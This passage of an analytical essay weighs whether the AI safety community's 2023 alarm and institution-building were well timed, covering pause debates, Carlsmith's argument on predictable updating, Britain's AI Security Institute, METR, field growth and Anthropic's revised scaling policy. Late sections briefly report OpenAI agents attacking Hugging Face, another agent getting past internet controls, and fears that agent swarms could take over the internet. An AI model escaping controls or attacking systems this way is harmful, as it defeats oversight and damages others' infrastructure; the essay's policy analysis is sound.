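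Her readers brought up Covid, and one thought that restrictions had made the public less willing to accept them again, so doing something once does not always make it easier to repeat. Another feared that a pause while risk was low could let China catch up and discredit the idea of pausing, and was "basically 50-50" on whether an early pause would make a later one more likely. A third thought the American government's recent controls on Anthropic's model Fable showed that the government could act quickly in an emergency. Someone else answered that a lasting international pause would still need public support, technical plans and several rounds of negotiation, which could easily take years.

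Davidson is still hesitant to say "pause now", but he supports efforts that bring a pause closer. Holly Elmore, an activist who led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, has argued that quarrelling over the exact date might prevent any pause, and Davidson gives this point some weight.

The argument that an early alarm uses up limited resources is weaker than it first appears when applied to 2023. No company paused, so none used up its lead. Advocates of a pause used up attention and perhaps some credibility, but it is unclear whether they could have saved either for later.

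### Fear that keeps rising

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine, whose advice on despair had come with an editors' warning in the LessWrong compilation, compared the community's fear to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but actually loops. He predicted that in 2028 people would admit that timelines had turned out a little longer than they thought, and then insist that artificial general intelligence was imminent.

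He imagined people trapped in a house. Frightening the others may save them if the house is on fire, but if it is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear only exhausts everyone while the house keeps sinking. He thought the community had been trying to scare people into action for about twenty years with ambiguous results, and that this might even have sped up AI. He had also seen frightened people deceive others about what their projects were for. As in his earlier advice, he suspected that pain was behind some of the fear, and he now traced that pain to early childhood. He admitted that he wasn't sure and that the idea would be hard to disprove.

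Valentine wanted people to agree in advance that they would seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt basically as it did in mid-2025. He didn't ask anyone to drop that focus immediately. He likened the agreement to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors give the order beforehand because it is easy to find a reason to hold on once the price has fallen.

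The first commenter objected that few people had predicted a disaster by 2028. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so about 80 per cent of recorded predictions would not support changing strategy in 2028. Another, whose median estimate was 2030 to 2032, expected to feel in 2028 that probably only a few years were left. A third proposed 2032 or 2034 instead, because growth in computing power should slow by about 2030 if transformative AI has not arrived.

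Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, the scenario on which Valentine had partly based his date, also replied. He now gave a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year before, and wrote that it was psychologically nice to have timelines that were lengthening again. His change of mind is slight evidence against Valentine, since the fear in a true Shepard tone would never ease.

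Valentine conceded that he hadn't known how many people expected a wait of a decade. He said his real question was what people would observe by 2028 if their fear came more from distress than from the facts. One answer was that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence for longer timelines, but very little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes.

The first commenter did agree that the shortest timelines get the most coverage, and expected many people to conclude that the community had confidently predicted them. Outsiders may therefore accuse the community of crying wolf if those dates pass, even though most of its members never predicted them.

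In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an August 2025 article in *The Atlantic*, Wong (2025) described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". "More panicked" fits Valentine's theory, and "harder to dismiss" suggests that the evidence was getting worse too. With fifteen months to go, Valentine's condition already looks hard to meet, because few people would call the months since the break-in at Hugging Face basically the same as mid-2025.

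One reader thought people should relax more now and sprint harder near the end, and said that sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 "seems like exactly the wrong policy". Valentine agreed, but had not believed that relaxing immediately was a real option for the community.

### If GPT-4 was no surprise

Comparing how worried people became with what they had expected to see helps distinguish rising fear from rising danger. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to do this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), published two months after GPT-4's release. He noticed that when a new model impresses people, many who were not worried about extinction become much more worried. This is reasonable if the model surprised them, but if it was about as good as they expected, they should already have taken it into account.

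The rule, which comes from probability theory, is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith imagined someone who is 80 per cent sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. Someone who says 10 per cent today but expects to say 50 after seeing the model is inconsistent.

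The same rule limits how much people can expect their worry to grow. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will rise by a factor of *x*. Someone whose estimate is 1 per cent should see at most a 1 in 10 chance of it ever reaching 10 per cent, because a 1 in 10 chance of 10 per cent already accounts for the full 1 per cent.

Carlsmith had broken this rule himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that someone would develop sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. By these numbers, he would be about 92 per cent confident that things would be all right if such AI arrived. He realised he would be far more scared than that, and soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate.

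Suppose a researcher in 2021 was 80 per cent sure of seeing a model as good as GPT-4 by 2023, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. Even if she saw no risk in a world without such a model, its arrival could raise her estimate to 12.5 per cent at most. If she jumps to 30 per cent, then either she is too worried now or she wasn't worried enough in 2021, when her estimate should have been at least 24 per cent. The rule shows that her two estimates conflict, but not which one she should revise. She may also have learned something besides what GPT-4 can do. Carlsmith accepted, for instance, that unexpected warnings from experts could justify more worry.

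Someone who thinks the alarm of 2023 was excessive can compare it to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger knows that a crash will seem much more likely once he is on board, but that is no reason to raise his estimate beforehand. Carlsmith considered this case and still tended to trust his future self, who would have more information. He concluded that his earlier calm had been the mistake. If other people were in his position, they also became alarmed too late.

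The Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023) describes a rough model of AI timelines that Carlsmith and a colleague had built years earlier. The model included a "wake-up", the point at which the world starts to take AI seriously, and the reaction to ChatGPT looked to him very much like it. He had predicted such a moment intellectually, but it had felt unreal, and he now thought he had given that feeling too much weight.

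Carlsmith also showed that some increases in worry are both predictable and reasonable. For example, a person in a boat might think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. When they get there and see no sign, the risk rises to 10 per cent, as they had thought it probably would. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, and probably survivable, should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches. This answers part of Valentine's complaint, but it can't justify a jump from 8 to 50 per cent when the river looks just as predicted.

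An interviewer from the Future of Life Institute asked Carlsmith whether people should be reassured if companies kept releasing more capable models without a disaster. Carlsmith thought this was weak evidence, because the worry had always been about systems above some threshold that current models had not reached. That is a fair reply to people who say the community raised a false alarm, but it can also become an excuse for never feeling reassured. Carlsmith recalled overhearing someone in 2018 say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical ones for comfort. Anyone who became more afraid in 2023 because of GPT-4's abilities should also have been able to name a result that would have made them less afraid.

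Carlsmith could find his mistake because he had published his numbers in 2021. Few of the people who became frightened in 2023 had done that, so it is hard to tell how many had been too calm before and how many were overreacting.

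## The view that 2023 was the right moment to act

People who defend acting in 2023 can accept much of this criticism, because their case doesn't depend on crunch time having begun or even being close. They argue that public attention gave governments and companies a reason to set up new institutions, and that those institutions would need years to become useful.

Suppose a government will need a team by 2028 that can test AI models for dangerous abilities, and that such a team takes three years to hire staff, get access to models and learn the work. The government has to start by 2025. But ministers rarely spend money on a danger that nobody is talking about, so the team's supporters also have to wait for a year when people are talking about it. If 2023 is such a year and 2025 may not be, they should act in 2023, even if they think the danger is further off. A long wait before the danger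 arrives, which was a reason to hold back in the argument about crying wolf, is useful here because it gives the government time to set up the team.

The argument fails if the institutions turned out to be useless, if governments and companies would have created them anyway, or if a better opportunity was coming soon enough.

### What people in the field said that year

In a late 2023 EA Forum discussion about how people's views had changed, one user reported lowering their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 30 to 25 per cent, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously in a way the user hadn't predicted. The model's abilities had hardly surprised them, and their timelines had not changed. The change fits Carlsmith's rule, because the surprising news was about governments.

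The same user was about to join Britain's new AI Safety Institute. They thought much of the benefit of such bodies came from building expertise in policy and testing before it was needed, since waiting until the threat of misaligned AI was imminent might be too late. But they thought pausing AI development in a year or two would be better than pausing it immediately.

Another user had also lowered their estimate, by a moderate amount, because the range of acceptable opinion had shifted so far, though shorter timelines had cancelled out some of the improvement. The user no longer worried that the AI safety community were all "cranks", now that Hinton and Bengio had spoken up, and was more hopeful about testing models because governments and companies seemed open to it.

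These were two people, and one had just taken a job that depended on the new attention. Their lower estimates were also forecasts, since by late 2023 governments had promised much more than they had done.

### How Britain's taskforce turned to safety

Britain's first response to ChatGPT was mostly about keeping up. In March 2023, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in a review of its foreign and defence policy. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The review came out the day before GPT-4 and more than two weeks before the pause letter became public.

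In April, the taskforce received £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure for foundation models and in buying AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told Tech Monitor that he would take the taskforce's advice before deciding whether Britain should build its own model to compete with OpenAI's and Google's.

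The plan changed within about two months. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The UK government (2023) now said the taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety. TIME later reported that Sunak had persuaded each company to let the taskforce test its latest models for dangers before release. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

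In June, Sunak announced at London Tech Week that some of the £100 million would pay for safety research, the New Statesman reported. Days later he put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April urging companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he said AI safety "until now has been under-resourced". The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, so that Hogarth could make decisions quickly.

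In November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. At the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that companies would give governments early access to their systems. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found that the promise came with few details.

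The institute then had to hire people who could earn far more at AI companies. Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, reported that Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. By September 2024, the institute had completed two tests of unreleased models, one of them Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leung, who was not a neutral judge, told Perrigo that the institute was then the best single place to have a model evaluated across a range of serious risks.

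Those two tests came 18 months after the government announced the taskforce, even though the team had money, the prime minister's support and permission to move fast. This is good evidence that such institutions take time to build. A government starting later could copy some of the methods and might need less time.

### What the institute does now

In February 2025, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government stressed that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and Hogarth insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had asked the institute to study social problems such as bias and the manipulation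 of public opinion, and that the institute had invited grant applications on them.

The new remit therefore dropped the risks that AI ethics researchers cared about most and kept most of those that had worried the AI safety community. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment research projects.

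Britain's AI Security Institute still cannot order companies to do anything. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. By August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was willing to consider a law forcing companies to have models tested before release. ITPro's *Reports* also quotes him calling Britain's early access to models "really, really unique", since only the United States had the same access.

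The institute has so far outlived two changes of prime minister. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department it belonged to and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Hogarth, still its chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. In September, the government made Leung the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, which sets overall AI strategy and is unrelated to Sunak's taskforce.

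### METR and the first safety frameworks

METR depended less on the public attention of 2023, since Barnes's team was already working at ARC in 2022. On 19 September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took its present name, METR. That month it also offered to pay for difficult tasks with tested solutions, which it could use to measure how well AI agents work without human help.

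METR's main work is still measuring agents, and it is now best known for estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Companies and governments use these estimates to measure how fast AI is advancing.

Government attention probably gave more people a use for METR's results, though it did not create METR. In 2022, a finding that a model could copy itself would have interested a few specialists. By the end of 2023, a government institute was doing similar tests, and companies had begun to publish rules for responding to the results.

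Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on the day Barnes's team announced its departure from ARC. A week later the team described the basic components of such policies and why it found them promising for reducing catastrophic risks. Under such a policy, a company names in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current protections, such as giving substantial help in building a biological weapon. The company tests for signs of those abilities during development. If it finds them, it has to strengthen its protections before it continues, and stop if it can't.

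People who disagreed about timelines could support this same policy, whether they expected dangerous models in 2025 or 2040, because test results would determine when the expensive precautions began. It also partly answered the objection to pausing too soon, since a company would stop only once it had found a reason to.

OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write or follow one. Companies still use the frameworks to decide what protections a new model needs before release, although some have since weakened their promises.

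The cause of the frameworks is harder to establish. Karnofsky had turned to safety standards, and Barnes's team to the tests they require, before the pause letter appeared, so the idea did not come from that spring's campaign. But governments gave companies a reason to put their policies in writing. Before the Bletchley summit, British ministers asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and several did. Companies that expect regulation also have an interest in showing that they can regulate themselves.

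### How much the field grew

If 2023 was the right moment to act, the field should have grown faster afterwards than it would have otherwise. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed count, McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy staff grew from 100 to 500.

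McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. One reader objected that this misses university researchers and others who work on safety at organisations that don't use the label, and McAleese agreed. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said his count of 25 people there was too high, because perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. His technical list also includes Apart Research twice. The totals are rough, and the number of people working on AI safety anywhere is probably higher.

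Sorting his lists by the year in which each organisation began gives a more useful test.

| Year founded | Technical organisations | Policy, governance and advocacy organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

(Apart Research counts once. The lists for 2025 were incomplete when McAleese published them.)

The number of technical organisations founded each year rose quickly before ChatGPT and then levelled off. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it can explain almost none of the 14 founded that year. Founders in 2024 may have been responding to the events of 2023, but they started only 15 organisations, one more than in 2022.

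McAleese's forecasts also suggest that the technical field would have grown a great deal without the public attention of 2023. His 2022 model of the field's growth implied 484 technical staff in 2025. He counted 620, or 28 per cent more. Part of the difference could come from organisations he had missed in 2022. The British institute alone accounts for 50 of the 620.

Policy, governance and advocacy organisations followed a different pattern. Eight began between 2020 and 2022, and 18 in 2023 and 2024. About 195 of the 489 people he counted work at organisations founded since the start of 2023. Of those, 85 work for the British institute, its American counterpart or the European Union's AI Office, so this part of the field grew largely because governments started hiring.

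The fivefold increase is probably exaggerated, though. The other 294 people work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Either those organisations nearly tripled in size in three years, or the estimate of 100 for 2022 was too low. McAleese found that a straight line fits the growth of this part of the field since 2010 quite well, despite some acceleration around 2023.

Training programmes also grew, and their organisers expected to offer 2,000 or more research fellowships in 2026. But the best known, MATS, had started in 2021. By late 2023, one of the EA Forum users who had compared their views thought that attracting more applicants had become less important, because competition for places was already so strong. The programmes were short of people who could supervise participants.

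### What ChatGPT's popularity would have produced alone

The British taskforce allows a rough comparison of policy before and after the public warnings of 2023. The government announced it more than three months after ChatGPT's release, but before the pause letter and Hogarth's essay appeared. The original plan for infrastructure, procurement and perhaps a national model is therefore the best available guess at how Britain would have responded to ChatGPT alone. That plan included safety, but mainly as a quality of the AI that Britain would build and buy.

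By June, some of that money was going to research on the most severe risks, under a chairman who had publicly called for a slowdown. GPT-4 had come out in the meantime and may have been enough to worry ministers on its own. But a better chatbot gives a government at least as much reason to build its own as to test other people's for signs that they could escape human control, so someone had to persuade ministers that the testing was worth doing.

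Officials attributed governments' interest in AI to ChatGPT. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Record also attributed the taskforce to the attention that followed ChatGPT. Anderljung and Korinek, who favour strict oversight of the most advanced models, wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that ChatGPT's launch had "caught the world off-guard" and started conversations across the globe. These accounts explain well why governments became interested in AI, but less well why some became interested in the risk of extinction.

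Critics credited the AI safety community with more influence, and objected to it. In October 2023, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* warned of conflicts of interest and of the influence of effective altruists on the taskforce. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington complained that lawmakers were being pushed to focus on existential risk by "sheer force of repetition", often with little evidence. Critics and campaigners both have reason to exaggerate the campaign's power, but their agreement that it was working is some evidence of influence.

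Some of that influence was probably private. The company heads who met Sunak in May had more access than any campaigner, and Hassabis could have briefed him without a public letter. The pause letter and PauseAI do not deserve credit for everything that changed after March.

Somebody else might also have proposed the same institution. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, suggested in 2023 that Britain create a national laboratory called Sentinel to test, understand and control advanced AI, and eventually advise a British and an international regulator. A staff member described the plan on the EA Forum in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, so the institute had some contact with the AI safety community, but it did not need that community to bring the plan to ministers' attention. Britain might therefore have founded a testing body by 2024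 or 2025 even without the open letters.

ChatGPT's popularity did little to determine how governments responded, as a comparison with the United States shows. Americans used it as eagerly as the British, and their government also founded an equivalent institute in 2023. But by late 2026, the American institute had a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British one's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The warnings were at least as loud in the United States, so they can't explain the difference either. Sunak's personal interest and the freedom he gave Hogarth seem to have mattered more.

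ChatGPT got politicians interested in AI safety, and the people who had a plan ready strongly influenced what happened next. This is a better argument for the pivots than for public alarm. It is also an argument for starting early, as Barnes's team did, early enough to have something to offer in 2023.

### A better opportunity in 2026

Someone who thinks the community should have waited could point to the end of 2026, when politicians were more worried than they were in 2023. On 29 November, the directors of the AI Security Institute sent the Prime Minister a warning, which the government published the next day (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that there was no reliable evidence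 that current safety techniques would be good enough for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee that day. He said he wanted the G20 to agree on rules for AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

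Besides the institute, he was thinking about a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He told the committee there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. With the attack in the news, he might have given a speech about AI even if the institute had not existed.

But the institute could give him measurements as well as an opinion. It had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete without help was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. To measure a change in that rate, its researchers needed results from several generations of models. A government that founded its institute after the attack in November 2026 would have had none of those results. At the pace of the British taskforce, the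 new institute would have completed its first two tests of unreleased models around the middle of 2028.

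## The view that the response was too small or aimed at the wrong things

Many of the people who campaigned in 2023 wanted AI companies to slow down, but no company did. Some critics conclude that the community's plans were sound but needed more staff, money, signatures and protests. Others conclude that the plans were wrong. If so, more effort would mostly have been wasted.

A funder with $10 million to give in 2024 would have had to decide which critics were right. If the effort was too small, she should have funded another pause campaign and more people to test models. If it served the wrong plan, she should have checked which of her existing projects no longer made sense, and perhaps stopped funding them.

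### What the campaigns asked for and what followed

| Demand in 2023 | Who made it | What had followed by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute | No developer halted in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some training in 2026. |
| Shared safety rules and audits by outside experts | Future of Life Institute | Companies wrote separate safety frameworks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. |
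| Regulators and laws for advanced AI | Future of Life Institute | California, New York and the European Union require safety frameworks. The United States has no equivalent federal law. |
| A worldwide halt to the largest training runs | Yudkowsky, PauseAI | There is no treaty. Two members of Congress have a bill to ban superintelligence. |
| Making the risk of extinction a global priority | Center for AI Safety | Governments acknowledged catastrophic risks at Bletchley. Political interest then fell, and recovered in 2026. |

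Companies and governments conceded most on testing and publishing, which took some staff time and caused companies some embarrassment, and least on halting development, which could make a company fall behind its competitors. These outcomes alone don't show that the effort was too small. A larger campaign might have won some of the harder demands too, but the same pattern would appear if no campaign of a realistic size could have won them.

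Defenders of the 2023 effort answer that a small community could never have stopped a commercial race. The field had about 400 full-time workers in early 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, later gave about $750 million a year across all its causes, less than 8% of that investment. Twice as many campaigners would still have faced the same companies and investors. So the fact that the race continued is poor evidence about how hard or how well the community worked.

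This reply is convincing about the race, but it would also excuse having done nothing. It is fairer to judge the community by what a few hundred people could plausibly achieve. One such goal was to get a single company to promise in writing to stop under stated conditions. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the pledge covered deployment as well as development.

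The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until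 its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the case campaigners feared most in 2023, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, so Anthropic would be free to carry on. It also warned that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it dropped the pledge before the pledge had required it to stop.

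Anthropic (2026) explained what had gone wrong with its old policy when it announced the new one. The company had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

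Politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And some protections that Anthropic expected to need later were more than any one company could provide. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

These reasons support both complaints about 2023. The work on testing may have been too small, since more researchers might have produced better tests. But the plan assumed that governments would respond to good evidence, and better tests would not have made them respond. Anthropic now calls government engagement "a long-term project" and says it does not happen by itself as AI improves.

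Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing the company to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it has used on relevant models since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and Anthropic thinks the policy's principles helped inform the laws in California, New York and Europe.

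Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In a personal defence on the EA Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider wrote that the policy had always allowed revisions and had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider conceded that readers could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

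Anthropic encouraged that impression when it described itself, in its notes on the October 2024 version, as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Even so, if the exception was there from the start, people who counted the pledge as a success of 2023 had achieved less than they thought. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and late May 2026.

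### Lintz's case that the plans were out of date

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Alex Lintz (2025) argued that events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. He thought there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time" and wanted people to reconsider what they were working on. Habryka had gone further in 2022, when he suspected that some of the field's work did harm.

Lintz listed seven developments. People's timelines had shortened, and Donald Trump had become president. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could give better answers by using more computing power while it worked on them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched it far more cheaply. Companies were planning enormous data centres, and he expected them to use more of their best models internally before releasing them. The risk of an AI catastrophe had largely dropped out of the news.

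In 2023, some people had favoured a "surgical pause", which depended on a long Western lead over China. Lintz put the lead at 3 to 12 months and expected China to be able to steal American models anyway. If he was right, there would be little or no time for such a pause.

He also thought many people in AI governance had planned for another Democratic administration. Working with Britain and the European Union looked less useful to him, since Trump was unlikely to copy their rules. He expected little from a strict US federal law, or from international agreements not designed with Trump in mind. But he thought Trump might be better placed than a Democrat to negotiate a treaty with China.

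Controls on computing power had been central to the pause letter and to Yudkowsky's article. DeepSeek's efficiency made Lintz slightly less confident in these controls, though he still considered them very important. He was more critical of rules that apply only when a company releases a model, because the company might be using the most dangerous models internally long before their release. He thought the extinction statement had helped make AI risk look like a permanent part of public debate, but it had not remained one by January 2025.

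Lintz's points about o1's costs and the new data centres concern the situation in 2025 more than any plan made two years earlier. These developments could make an old plan fail, but nobody in 2023 could reasonably have planned around DeepSeek. A strategy could have suited 2023 and still needed changing in 2025, so his argument is better evidence that plans needed revising than that the original response was a mistake.

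Readers on LessWrong disputed Lintz's premises. One argued that DeepSeek should lengthen timelines, because investors would stop paying for expensive models that a rival could copy and give away. That prediction now looks wrong, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026. Another reader told Lintz that he was in an echo chamber and that the people around him had poor reasons for their short timelines.

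His forecasts have a mixed record. The United States still had no federal law of the kind he had given up on, and his worry about internal use has become common. But he was too pessimistic about Britain, whose institute kept testing models and warned its prime minister in 2026, and the lack of news coverage ended that summer. He had recommended demonstrating dangerous capabilities to get attention, and OpenAI's agents provided such a demonstration by accident when they attacked Hugging Face.

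### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories that day (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described the letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.

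The employees feared that AI systems would speed up AI research so much that people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the American government to back work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the employees did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

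Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All might be better off if they slowed down together, but each keeps going because any company that slows alone falls behind. The Future of Life Institute's staff had said much the same in March 2023.

The 2026 signatories had far more power than those of 2023 but asked for less. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but Zvi quotes it as expecting the need to slow down to come "at some point in the future". In 2023, the institute had replied "That point is now" to a similar phrase from OpenAI.

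In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they described coordinated slowing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Anthropic's chief executive made his own proposal days later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress,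 and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that most worried Amodei, which comes from models that companies use internally to build better ones.

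In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei had wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, because laws take time.

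### What the companies did about it

Altman told interviewers that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI specified that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. It paused training of its most capable models again after another agent got past its internet controls in September, according to the Associated Press. These pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing, but not that it would stop because campaigners asked, since OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems.

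Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks and possibly longer. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, more than 100 others were due to follow, and the company found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could reverse them more easily than it had reversed its pledge to pause.

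Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November, when he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit models to outside tests and admit evaluators. Regulators could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, though he proposed no specific thresholds. A company with a much more capable new model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, but could use it for safety work during that time.

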